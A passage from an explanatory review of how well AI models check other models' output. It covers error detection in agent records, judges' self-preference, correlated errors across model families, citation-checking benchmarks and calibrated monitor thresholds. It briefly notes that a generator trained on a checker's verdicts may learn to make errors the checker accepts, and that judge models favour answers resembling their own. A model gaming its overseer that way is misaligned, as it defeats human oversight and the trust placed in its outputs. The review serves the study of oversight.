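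- **Planning:** the agent acts on an assumption that nothing supports. For example, it decides to search Australian films first because an actor is Australian.
- **Tool use:** the agent sends a tool the wrong request, such as a search for flights to the wrong city.
- **Reading results:** the agent misstates what a tool returned. In one record, a database gives an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports 8.

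On English records, the best models gave the correct verdict 72 percent of the time. Most models did no better than guessing on Chinese records. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never answered "uncertain" on the Chinese records and scored exactly 50 percent, the same score it would get by flagging every record.

General knowledge helps little with checking such records. A model may already know that Samsung uses Tizen, but it can learn only from the record that the database returned a 5. The checker has to compare the user's request, the tool descriptions, and each call and result, which may be many steps apart. A mistake also carries over into later steps. If the user wanted to go to Paris but the model searched for flights to Berlin, every later step can be consistent with the search results and still be wrong.

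Planning errors were the hardest to detect. The models flagged 73 percent of records with planning errors, compared with 82 percent for tool-use errors and 84 percent for misread results. This makes sense because a misread result conflicts with a specific line in the record, while a planning error such as an unsupported assumption may look like reasonable initiative. These rates look high compared with the overall scores because the models also flagged many correct records.

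To fix an error, a developer needs to know where in the record it occurred. When Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly flagged a record as containing an error, it identified the step where the error began in 76 percent of English records and 55 percent of Chinese records.

Some of the difficulty may come from the benchmark. When people checked a sample of the changes meant to plant errors, they judged 98 percent of the changes to text valid, but only 92 percent of those to English agent records and 84 percent of those to Chinese ones. If a change doesn't create an error, a checker that correctly passes the record loses points.

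### How the definition of an error changes the score

A detection rate depends on what the benchmark's designers count as an error. The 14-day deadline in the lease example was not supported by the source but may be true. If it is, flagging it counts as a correct detection on a benchmark that tests for support from the source, but as a false alarm on one that tests for truth.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare error labeling across many benchmarks. Some benchmarks give each answer a single label, so a checker can score well without locating the error. Others split the answer into claims, so the score also depends on how finely it is split. Others require the checker to mark the wrong words, and scoring then needs a rule for how closely those marks must match a person's.

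Suppose a person marks "within 60 days of purchase" as the error in the refund message, and the checker marks only "60 days". The score could be any of these:

- **Exact match:** 0, because the two marks are different.
- **Shared characters:** 0.42. The checker marked 7 characters, the person marked 26, and 7 are in both, so F1 is 2 × 7 / (7 + 26).
- **Containment:** 1, because the checker's mark lies wholly inside the person's.
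- **Whole sentences:** 1, because both marks are in the same sentence.

In a similar example from Belikova and Rykov, one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00. They also show that people differ in where they mark errors. They took answers that several people had marked, treated one person's marks as a checker's output, and compared them with everyone else's. When they counted a character as wrong if anyone else had marked it, the exact-match score was 0.07, the shared-character score was 0.57 and the containment score was 0.75. A low exact-match score is therefore weak evidence that a checker has missed the error.

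The containment score, which Belikova and Rykov propose, has the opposite weakness, because a checker that marks a single character inside every wrong passage gets a perfect score. They recommend reporting containment with a measure of overlap.

Existing benchmarks mostly don't test whether checkers catch omissions. A checker can't mark words that are missing from an answer, and none of the error types that Belikova and Rykov list from these benchmarks is a plain omission. A developer who chooses the checker with the best published score could therefore still know nothing about how well it finds missing content.

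### Do planted errors stand for natural ones?

Researchers plant errors because they then know exactly what a checker should find. Natural errors are rarer, and experts have to find them first. But checkers can detect planted errors at a different rate than natural ones, because the planted errors are easier or harder to detect or because the mix of error types is different.

Planted errors are sometimes easier to catch than the mistakes models make themselves. Phan and colleagues found that models that usually recovered from a planted arithmetic slip rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Tests of AI reviewers have a related problem, because language models wrote many of the errors. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that other language models may easily notice these errors, which would make the detection rate too high.

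Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones. Litvak threw out the first set because the models found too many of the errors in it, and the final score partly reflects that decision. The score of 71 out of 100 is therefore not an upper limit on what the same model would catch in ordinary papers.

Qiu and colleagues tested the link by also running their 14 models on natural errors. For text, accuracy on planted errors correlated strongly with accuracy on natural ones (0.95 for English and 0.87 for Chinese). For English agent records, the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be chance. It was much higher for the detection rate alone (0.87), so the planted errors may still show which models flag the most faulty records. A high correlation means that the models rank similarly on both kinds of error, but every model could still catch natural errors at half the rate of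 planted ones.

The mix of errors can matter even more. A checker's overall detection rate is

*d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *d*₁ is its detection rate for the first kind of error, *w*₁ is that kind's share of all errors, and so on. Suppose a checker catches 75 percent of visible errors and 10 percent of omissions. If a tenth of all errors are omissions, it catches 68.5 percent overall. If half are omissions, it catches 42.5 percent. Litvak spread the errors evenly over the types, and nobody knows the true mix in psychology papers.

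Litvak suggests estimating the mix of error types from what the checkers find. If a checker catches 10 percent of one type of error in tests and finds five such errors in a set of real papers, the papers probably contain about 50. This assumes that the checker's findings are correct and that it catches natural errors at the same rate as planted ones. Litvak points out that the method also fails for any type of error that no system can catch, because there would be no findings to scale up.

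## Is a different model a better checker?

A different model is usually a better checker than the generator itself if it is at least as accurate. Models from competing companies share many of their mistakes, though, which reduces the benefit. When Microsoft has Claude review GPT's reports, the review can remove only the GPT errors that Claude recognises.

### How often two models accept the same false statement

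Suppose a generator and a checker both judge a large set of false statements. The generator accepts a share *p*₁ of them as true, and the checker accepts a share *p*₂. The share that both accept is the rate of false agreement:

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap to expect if the errors are unrelated. The rest is the extra overlap that arises when both models tend to err on the same statements. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation, which divides that extra overlap by the product of the two standard deviations.

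Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an example with error rates of 10 and 5 percent. Out of 1,000 false statements, the generator then accepts 100 and the checker 50. How many of these are the same statements depends on the correlation:

| Correlation of errors | Both accept the statement | Share of the generator's 100 errors that the checker misses |
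|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 50% |

For the middle row, the sum is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 0.025. False agreement can't exceed 5 percent, because the checker accepts only 5 percent of the false statements.

The last column matters most to a developer, because a checker that accepts only one false statement in 20 may still miss a quarter or even half of the errors that the generator actually makes.

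### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

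Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions themselves, because exam writers include tempting wrong options, and two people with nothing in common may choose the same one. But a checker faces a similar problem with common misconceptions, so the overlap is still a reason for caution.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but on Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. Sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while replacing one of two average models with a model one standard deviation more accurate added about 5.5 points. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

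As models become more accurate, they can agree on wrong answers less often overall, even while their remaining errors become more alike. The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and two accurate models have fewer of those.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.46 for pairs from different developers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

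### Different families, nearly the same false agreement

Gorbett and colleagues measured directly how much a change of model family reduces false agreement. A family is a group of related models released under one name, such as Llama or Qwen. They ran 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. For the comparison of families, they obtained each model's verdict with a probe of its internal activations. They used two types of probe:

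| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families clearly made their errors less alike, but false agreement fell by less than one point with one type of probe and rose slightly with the other. This is partly because two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed-family pairs, so they raised the error rate of those pairs.

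When Gorbett and colleagues left out the two families with only one model each, the mixed pairs were as accurate as the others, but the benefit was still small. With mass-mean probes, error rates were about 21 percent and the correlation fell by 0.07. By the formula, this lowers false agreement by 0.07 × 0.21 × 0.79, or roughly one percentage point. The measured drop was again from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, but was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. With logistic probes, false agreement was 8.4 percent for both kinds of pair.

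Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5 to 29 percent. A developer who picks a checker only because it comes from another company therefore ignores most of what determines false agreement.

These results are limited because both models judged the same fixed claims, not each other's answers. Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may be more closely correlated when one model reads another's text. They also never paired a model with itself, so the small difference between families doesn't show that self-checking is nearly as good as checking by another model.

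### What a test with opposite claims can reveal

To measure false agreement, someone normally has to establish which statements are false. Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that avoids this step for some errors. It presents each model separately with two opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger" instead. Exactly one must be true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, whichever claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake.

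In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the test finds six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and nothing distinguishes them from correct answers.

For the earlier refund message, the opposite claims would be "The customer can return the grinder" and "The customer cannot return the grinder". If both models misread the refund period as 60 days, both would accept the first claim and reject the second, so the test would not detect the error.

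The test could find between 30 and 78 percent of the false agreement in the models' direct yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset, after Gorbett and colleagues corrected for a tendency to answer "yes". For probes, it could find between 5 and 77 percent. A model trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself, so finding few contradictions may only mean that its errors are consistent. The test also fails when a program writes two "opposite" claims that are both true, because two correct models will then look as if they share an error.

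### When the checker reads another model's answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, did have models check each other's answers. They used 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including school maths, sudoku and science questions. They measured the benefit of a checker as

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

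In the first section's example of 1,000 answers, 90 percent of all answers are correct, compared with 97.6 percent of the accepted answers, a gain of 7.6 points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. As models became more accurate, they also became more likely to accept a wrong answer of their own or of a related model, but slightly less likely to accept one from another family. This is a much clearer advantage for a different model than Gorbett and colleagues found.

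Some of that advantage may come from which answers are checked. A strong model that checks other families also checks weaker models, whose answers contain more errors to remove, so its gain can be larger for that reason alone. However, Lu and colleagues also found that the checker accepted a larger share of wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, and that share doesn't rise just because there are more wrong answers.

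Another reason reasoning models gain little from checking themselves is that they often review their work while writing, so they have probably already removed the errors they can recognise. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73 percent from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 percent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Checking helped most with maths and logic and least with questions that depend on factual knowledge, where a different model can't help if neither model knows the fact.

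### Do models prefer their own answers?

A model may accept its own errors because it lacks the knowledge to notice them, or because it favours text like its own. Researchers call the second tendency self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured it with eight recent models and 620 questions from practising doctors. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the measure of self-preference was

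(average rank from the seven other models) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by the published figures, the other models ranked Sol's answers between fourth and fifth on average, while Sol ranked them near second.

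Comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other models give the same answer separates self-preference from quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of their competitors, but the other models also ranked them first overall. By this measure, its self-preference was 0.97 places, which was below average.

The effect appeared even though the names of the answers' writers were hidden, so hiding them is no remedy. Showing the names reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 places. Ansari and colleagues think models respond to familiar style, formatting or reasoning. The physicians' review was incomplete, so the rankings don't show which models judged the answers correctly.

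The preference extends to similar models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, although the small model had scored 41 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It marked 67 percent of a large Llama model's answers correct, compared with a multiple-choice score of 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

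Other evidence suggests that many earlier measurements of how much judges favour their own answers were too high. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. If the judge was just as likely to choose the replacement, the mistake came from the difficulty of the question rather than from self-preference.

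On one test, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answers 43.5 percent of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose the replacements. Qwen2.5 3B chose its own 41.4 percent of the time and the replacements slightly more often. When Roytburg and colleagues re-examined earlier findings, about half were no longer statistically significant.

Whether a different model is a better checker depends on why the first one makes mistakes. If the first favours answers in its own style, a different model of the same ability should do better. If the question is too hard for it, an equally capable model will probably do poorly too, and the developer needs a more capable one.

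Both problems can persist when a checker's verdict guides a rewrite. *Verification Mirage*, which found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers about medical images, also tested repeated correction. After five rounds, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but accepted by the checker. At most 6 percent had become correct.

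### A second review by the same model or another one

A developer who can run two reviews might use the generator's model for both or a different model for one. Song compared these options in the October 2026 experiment, using the 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, with 150 errors planted in them. Every reviewer in the table saw only the finished work, in a new session. The last two rows leave out one piece of work because a GPT-5.4 review of it failed.

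| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found 14 points more than two Claude reviews, a statistically significant gain. Its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only about 4 points and could easily be chance (95 percent interval −2.1 to 10.3). Much of the improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one.

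The two models found partly different errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. If their detections had been unrelated, they would have shared about 24 and found 96 in total instead of 85. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than a fresh Claude session (F1 of 24 to 27 percent, compared with 28.6).

The best checker may also depend on the material. Given the same instructions, Claude had the higher F1 on its own code (40.7 percent, against 29.8 for GPT-5.4), while GPT-5.4 had the higher F1 on the tutorials (40.7 percent, against 24.5 for Claude). Song did not test these differences for significance.

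The experiment has several weaknesses. It has a single author, Song, who excluded 14 failed sessions and one run of doubtful origin. That run isn't part of the comparison in the table, but the remaining records of Claude's reviews don't include Claude's raw output either, so nobody can verify them. Results also varied a lot between runs. Single Claude reviews of the whole set found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of these.

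Nearly three-quarters of all findings matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real flaws, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The matching program may also have undercounted Claude's successes, because it looked for Korean keywords and Claude wrote many of its reviews in English.

Song also repeated the comparison on published results for older models on another benchmark. A mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the generator's own model, a difference well within the range of chance.

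### More models, or a different method

If one outside model helps a little, a developer might hope that a panel of them helps a lot. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, the same judgement that many checkers make about a source and a statement. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. With *k* judges and an average error correlation *r*, the panel is worth about

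*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. On another, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

When all nine verdicts matched, they were right 90.9 percent of the time and wrong about one time in eleven. The test was hard because it used sentence pairs on which people disagree, and Kohli's judges included older models such as GPT-4o. Still, a developer shouldn't treat nine matching verdicts as nine separate confirmations.

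Pooling findings differs from voting because one reviewer is enough to raise a problem. In Litvak's test of psychology papers, the systems together caught 22 more planted errors than the best single system, but they made more than 3,600 comments in the process. People can add more variety than another model. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people's errors overlapped less with a model's errors than two models' errors overlapped with each other.

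Changing the method of checking can also bring out different errors. *Theoria* (2026) compares a checker that examines a solution step by step with two judges that read each solution whole. At least one of the three made a mistake on 15 problems, but all three failed on only two. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a developer can gain variety without using another company's model.

For the same reason, the model that generated the answer can still be a useful checker if the second stage gives it something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several options, including searching for evidence about one specific claim, comparing several attempts at the same task, and using a checklist based on past failures. In the refund example, the same model with the shop's current policy would be a better checker than a different model without it.

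Asking the same model to start again may not be enough. In *Verification Mirage*, models that answered a question again without seeing their wrong answer repeated the error, or gave a compatible one, in 79 percent of cases. In a narrower procedure that worked better, the model first identified a visible detail that would separate the answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. With this procedure, models accepted wrong answers less often, by 14.6 percentage points, than with the best other method that also judged independently of the proposed answer.

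### Should a developer choose for accuracy or for difference?

Accuracy deserves more weight than difference, because even a large drop in correlation may not make up for a checker's extra errors. Suppose the generator accepts 10 percent of false statements. One candidate checker accepts 5 percent, and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the generator's. Another accepts 15 percent, with a correlation of only 0.1. By the formula, false agreement is 2.5 percent with the first checker and 2.6 percent with the second.

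The most accurate checker depends on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models judge whether research reports and records of coding agents met specific requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding records, with 89.4 percent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6 percent on the reports, barely better than guessing, so it would be a poor checker for any generator, even one trained very differently.

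When two checkers are similarly accurate, the evidence favours the one from a different model family than the generator, especially if the other is the generator's own model. A developer can compare candidates by collecting wrong answers the generator has produced and counting how many each candidate flags. This detection rate reflects both the checker's accuracy and how much its errors differ from the generator's, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the correlation between their errors. The developer should also run the candidates on correct answers, since a checker that flags everything would get a perfect detection rate.

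With 200 wrong answers, a measured detection rate of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points. If a tenth of the generator's answers are wrong, people must check about 2,000 answers to find 200 wrong ones. The developer should repeat the test after changing either model. Training a generator on a checker's verdicts can weaken the check, because the generator may learn to make errors that the checker accepts.

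## How many alarms are false, and what do they cost?

When errors are rare, most of a checker's flags can be false even if it seldom flags a correct answer. In *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of citation checkers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 percent of the false references and flagged 15 percent of the real ones. At those rates, if 2 percent of references are false, only about one in nine of the references it flags would be false.

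### Precision when errors are rare

Suppose a checker examines *N* answers, of which a share *p* is wrong. With detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, it raises *Npd* correct flags and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, using the example checker from the first section, which has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

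| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |

The checker is equally good in every row. As wrong answers become rarer, the checker has fewer to catch, and the number of correct answers that can set off a false alarm rises toward 1,000.

The same formula is easier to use as odds:

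precision / (1 − precision) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*d* / *f*].

At 2 percent prevalence, there are 49 correct answers for every wrong one. For half of the flags to be right, the detection rate has to be 49 times the false alarm rate, so even a checker that caught every error could wrongly flag only about 2 percent of correct answers. When two checkers are compared at the same prevalence, the one with the higher ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate (*d*/*f*) has the higher precision.

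### HALLMARK and its 14 types of false reference

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references, 1,036 real and 1,490 false. A reference lists a paper's authors, title, year and venue (the conference or journal), and often a DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication. The test covers only these details, not whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it.

The real references come from a computer science database and are mostly papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the false ones by altering real references or having a model invent new ones, and added 108 from published papers. They grouped the 14 types by how much work a person needs to do to find the error:

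| Work needed | Types of false reference |
|---|---|
| A single check | A DOI that leads nowhere; an invented venue; placeholder authors such as "John Doe"; a date in the future |
| Comparing several details | Real authors with an invented title; the wrong venue; the wrong authors; a preprint cited as a conference paper; a real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; an author list with most names missing |
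| Close comparison across sources | A title that is one or two words off; a realistic but wholly invented paper; a preprint with the wrong venue and year |

The types of false reference are roughly equally common in the test but not in practice. Of 72 false references that the team traced to published papers, 40 were complete inventions. Models often catch these more easily than small changes to a real reference. In a separate set of references written by ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 96 percent of the complete inventions, but of the 11 references with the wrong authors that it gave a verdict on, it caught only 2.

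The main comparison used 1,119 of the references. False alarm rates ranged from 0.043, for a program that only looks up the DOI, to 0.702, for DeepSeek-V3.2. The table below applies the measured rates to 10,000 references, 200 of them false.

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags per real error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 0.218 | 0.043 | 44 | 421 | 11 |
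| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 95 | 490 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 181 | 1,509 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 167 | 4,028 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 182 | 6,880 | 39 |
| Rule-based tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 | 198 | 363 | 3 |

For Claude Opus 4.7, the formula gives a precision of 0.02 × 0.906 / (0.02 × 0.906 + 0.98 × 0.154), or 10.7 percent. On the benchmark, where 54 percent of the references were false, its precision was 87 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 would catch one more false reference than Claude but raise about 5,400 more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro has better precision than either but would miss more than half of the false references. The team developed the tool in the last row alongside the test, so comparing it with the others isn't fair.

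The assumed prevalence of 2 percent may well be too high. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-generated text, found about 100 invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025. If each paper had 40 references, about one reference in 2,000 would be invented, and only about one in 330 of Claude's flags would be right. GPTZero probably missed some invented references, and rejected papers may contain more.

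A model's false alarm rate also varies over time and with the wording of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2 percent of the real references in May 2026 and 15.4 percent in September, with the same instruction. In a smaller test, rewording the instruction shifted a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models barely changed. Developers therefore can't rely on a published rate and have to keep measuring it themselves.

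When a reference checker raises a false alarm, a named author is wrongly accused of inventing a source. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references. It also reported that the checker had a significant false alarm rate.

### Failed lookups and recent papers

When models could look references up, they caught more false ones but also raised more false alarms. With up to five calls to a lookup tool per reference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99 percent of the false references but also flagged 43.1 percent of the real ones, compared with 12.7 percent without lookups in the same round of testing. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate was already high, so access to three public databases raised it only from 41.1 to 47.8 percent.

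Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to how the models used the results. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. To test this explanation, the team took the language model out and applied fixed rules to the same lookups in three databases:

| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 0.835 | 0.729 |
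| Flag if at least two have no match | 0.417 | 0.201 |
| Flag only if all three have no match | 0.251 | 0.049 |

Arithmetic explains most of the difference. If each of the three databases independently lacked 35 percent of real papers, at least one would lack a given paper 73 percent of the time (1 − 0.65³), but all three would lack it only 4 percent of the time (0.35³).

The strictest rule raises few false alarms but misses three-quarters of the false references, because a real title with the wrong authors still counts as a match. A checker can catch most of the missed references by also comparing the other details and flagging contradictions.

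A database lookup can also fail for technical reasons. During the team's tests, one service refused every request made with their access key. If a checker records such a failure as "no match", it flags an answer that it was unable to check.

Lookups don't always cause many false alarms. Among the references ChatGPT wrote, GPT-5.1 with the team's lookup tool flagged only 4.5 percent of the real ones, versus 47 percent in the main comparison. The real references in the ChatGPT set were journal articles that the databases covered well.

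Recent papers cause false alarms for a similar reason. A model has little information about papers published after its training data ends, and many models flag unfamiliar papers as invented. On 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose to 75.9 percent. Eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5 and 88.7 percent of these papers.

Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 7.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 12.0 percent. Their training data is among the most recent and may include many of these papers, so it isn't clear that they would judge unfamiliar ones any better. Reminding a model of its training cutoff reduced false alarms, but mostly because the model then declined to give a verdict. Databases don't fully solve the problem, because they also take time to add new papers.

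### Rules first, then a model

The tool in the last row of the main table is a cascade of two checkers, the first cheaper than the second. The first is bibtex-updater, a program that one of the HALLMARK researchers wrote. It checks every reference and flags those where the databases agree that the paper is absent or their records contradict the reference's details. When it can't decide, it passes the reference to the second checker, a language model that can look things up.

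Of the 1,119 references, bibtex-updater flagged 384, passed 498 and sent 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude flagged 151 of these, passed two and left 84 undecided. The published rates of 0.990 and 0.037 count the undecided references as flagged.

These counts suggest that Claude contributed very little to the result. If the system had flagged all 237 unresolved references without using Claude, only two verdicts would have changed. Claude mainly turned 151 doubtful cases into definite flags.

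The test also favours this design. The team developed the program alongside the list of error types, so it treats the program's score as an upper bound. It also confirmed most of the real references in at least two databases before including them, which suits a program that looks references up. Ordinary bibliographies contain books, reports and web pages that such databases often lack. On a second set of references from the same conferences, the cascade's false alarm rate was 0.058. At 2 percent prevalence, that rate would make about one flag in four correct.

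### Setting the threshold

Many checkers give each answer a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for flagging it. If a low score means that an answer is probably wrong, raising the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. Changing the threshold can't reduce both missed errors and false alarms at once. That requires a score that better distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

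A developer could try several thresholds on marked answers and pick one with an acceptable false alarm rate, but the rate on new answers may be higher by chance. Conformal risk control corrects for this. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses it in its CRC Monitor. A second model scores each step of a solution while the generator is still writing, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first score below the threshold. For a finished answer, this is the same as comparing its lowest score with the threshold.

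To limit false alarms to a share *ε*, the developer collects *n* answers known to be correct, the calibration data. If a threshold would flag *k* of them, it is acceptable when

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*.

The developer then uses the highest acceptable threshold. With 99 correct answers and a limit of 10 percent, *k* can be at most 9, so the developer sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new correct answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The monitor flags it only if it ranks among the lowest ten, which has a 10 percent chance.

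This argument holds only if new answers resemble the calibration data. A threshold set for GPT-5.1 on papers from 2021 to 2023 would probably cause far more false alarms on papers from 2025. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold whose false alarm rate exceeds it. Schirmer and colleagues describe a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, but it catches fewer errors. The same method can limit missed errors instead if it is calibrated on answers known to be wrong, but false alarms may then be frequent.

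Limiting the false alarm rate doesn't guarantee that most flags are right. In the experiments on maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 percent and Mistral-7B, an older, weaker model, solved 26 percent. When the monitor was allowed to flag at most 20 percent of correct solutions, it caught about 75 percent of Claude's wrong solutions and 80 percent of Mistral's, according to the rounded figures in *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*. If the false alarm rate was exactly 20 percent, about 92 percent of the flags on Mistral's solutions were right, compared with only 29 percent of those on Claude's.

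Users may care more about the error rate among the answers they receive. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a way to limit this rate directly. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step for as long as the measured error rate, plus a margin for chance, stays within the target. With the standard margin, a target of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, the condition is

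measured error rate + √[ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*)] ≤ 0.05,

where *n* is the number of calibration answers that pass. Even if none of them is wrong, *n* has to be at least 738. A small company may not have that many marked answers.

### The accuracy of what passes and the share that passes

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gives figures on both for a system that makes predictions from clinical notes. Without a check, 71.5 percent of its predictions were right. The check let 72.3 percent of the predictions through, and 84.4 percent of those were right. The published numbers imply these approximate counts:

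| | Passed | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 564 | 861 | 1,425 |
| Correct | 3,051 | 524 | 3,575 |
| Total | 3,615 | 1,385 | 5,000 |

The check removed 60 percent of the errors users would have seen. But the share of all cases that automatically received a correct prediction fell from 71.5 to 61 percent, and someone has to deal with the 1,385 cases it withheld.

Stacking several checks withholds even more correct answers. InfoQ's test used six layers. If each layer independently passed 90 percent of correct records, only 53 percent of those records would pass all six. InfoQ recommends fixing the initial data extraction step before adding more checks, because later layers can't recover what that step got wrong. It also recommends replacing generation with an exact lookup wherever possible.

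*Trust but Verify* (2026) has one model question another's answers to identify a subset that deserves more trust. The paper describes this method as "not an accuracy booster". The subset can be small. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) made models decline questions they probably couldn't answer, which substantially improved precision, but on one set of questions the models often answered fewer than 30 percent.

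Checkers can decline to give a verdict, and their scores then depend on how the tester counts those cases. When the reference checker bibtex-updater worked alone, it gave a verdict on 86 percent of the references. Among those, it caught 99.2 percent of the false ones and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the real ones. Its detection rate falls to 82.0 percent if the undecided references count as passed, and its false alarm rate rises to 14.0 percent if they count as flagged.

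### Computing cost, delay and reviewers' time

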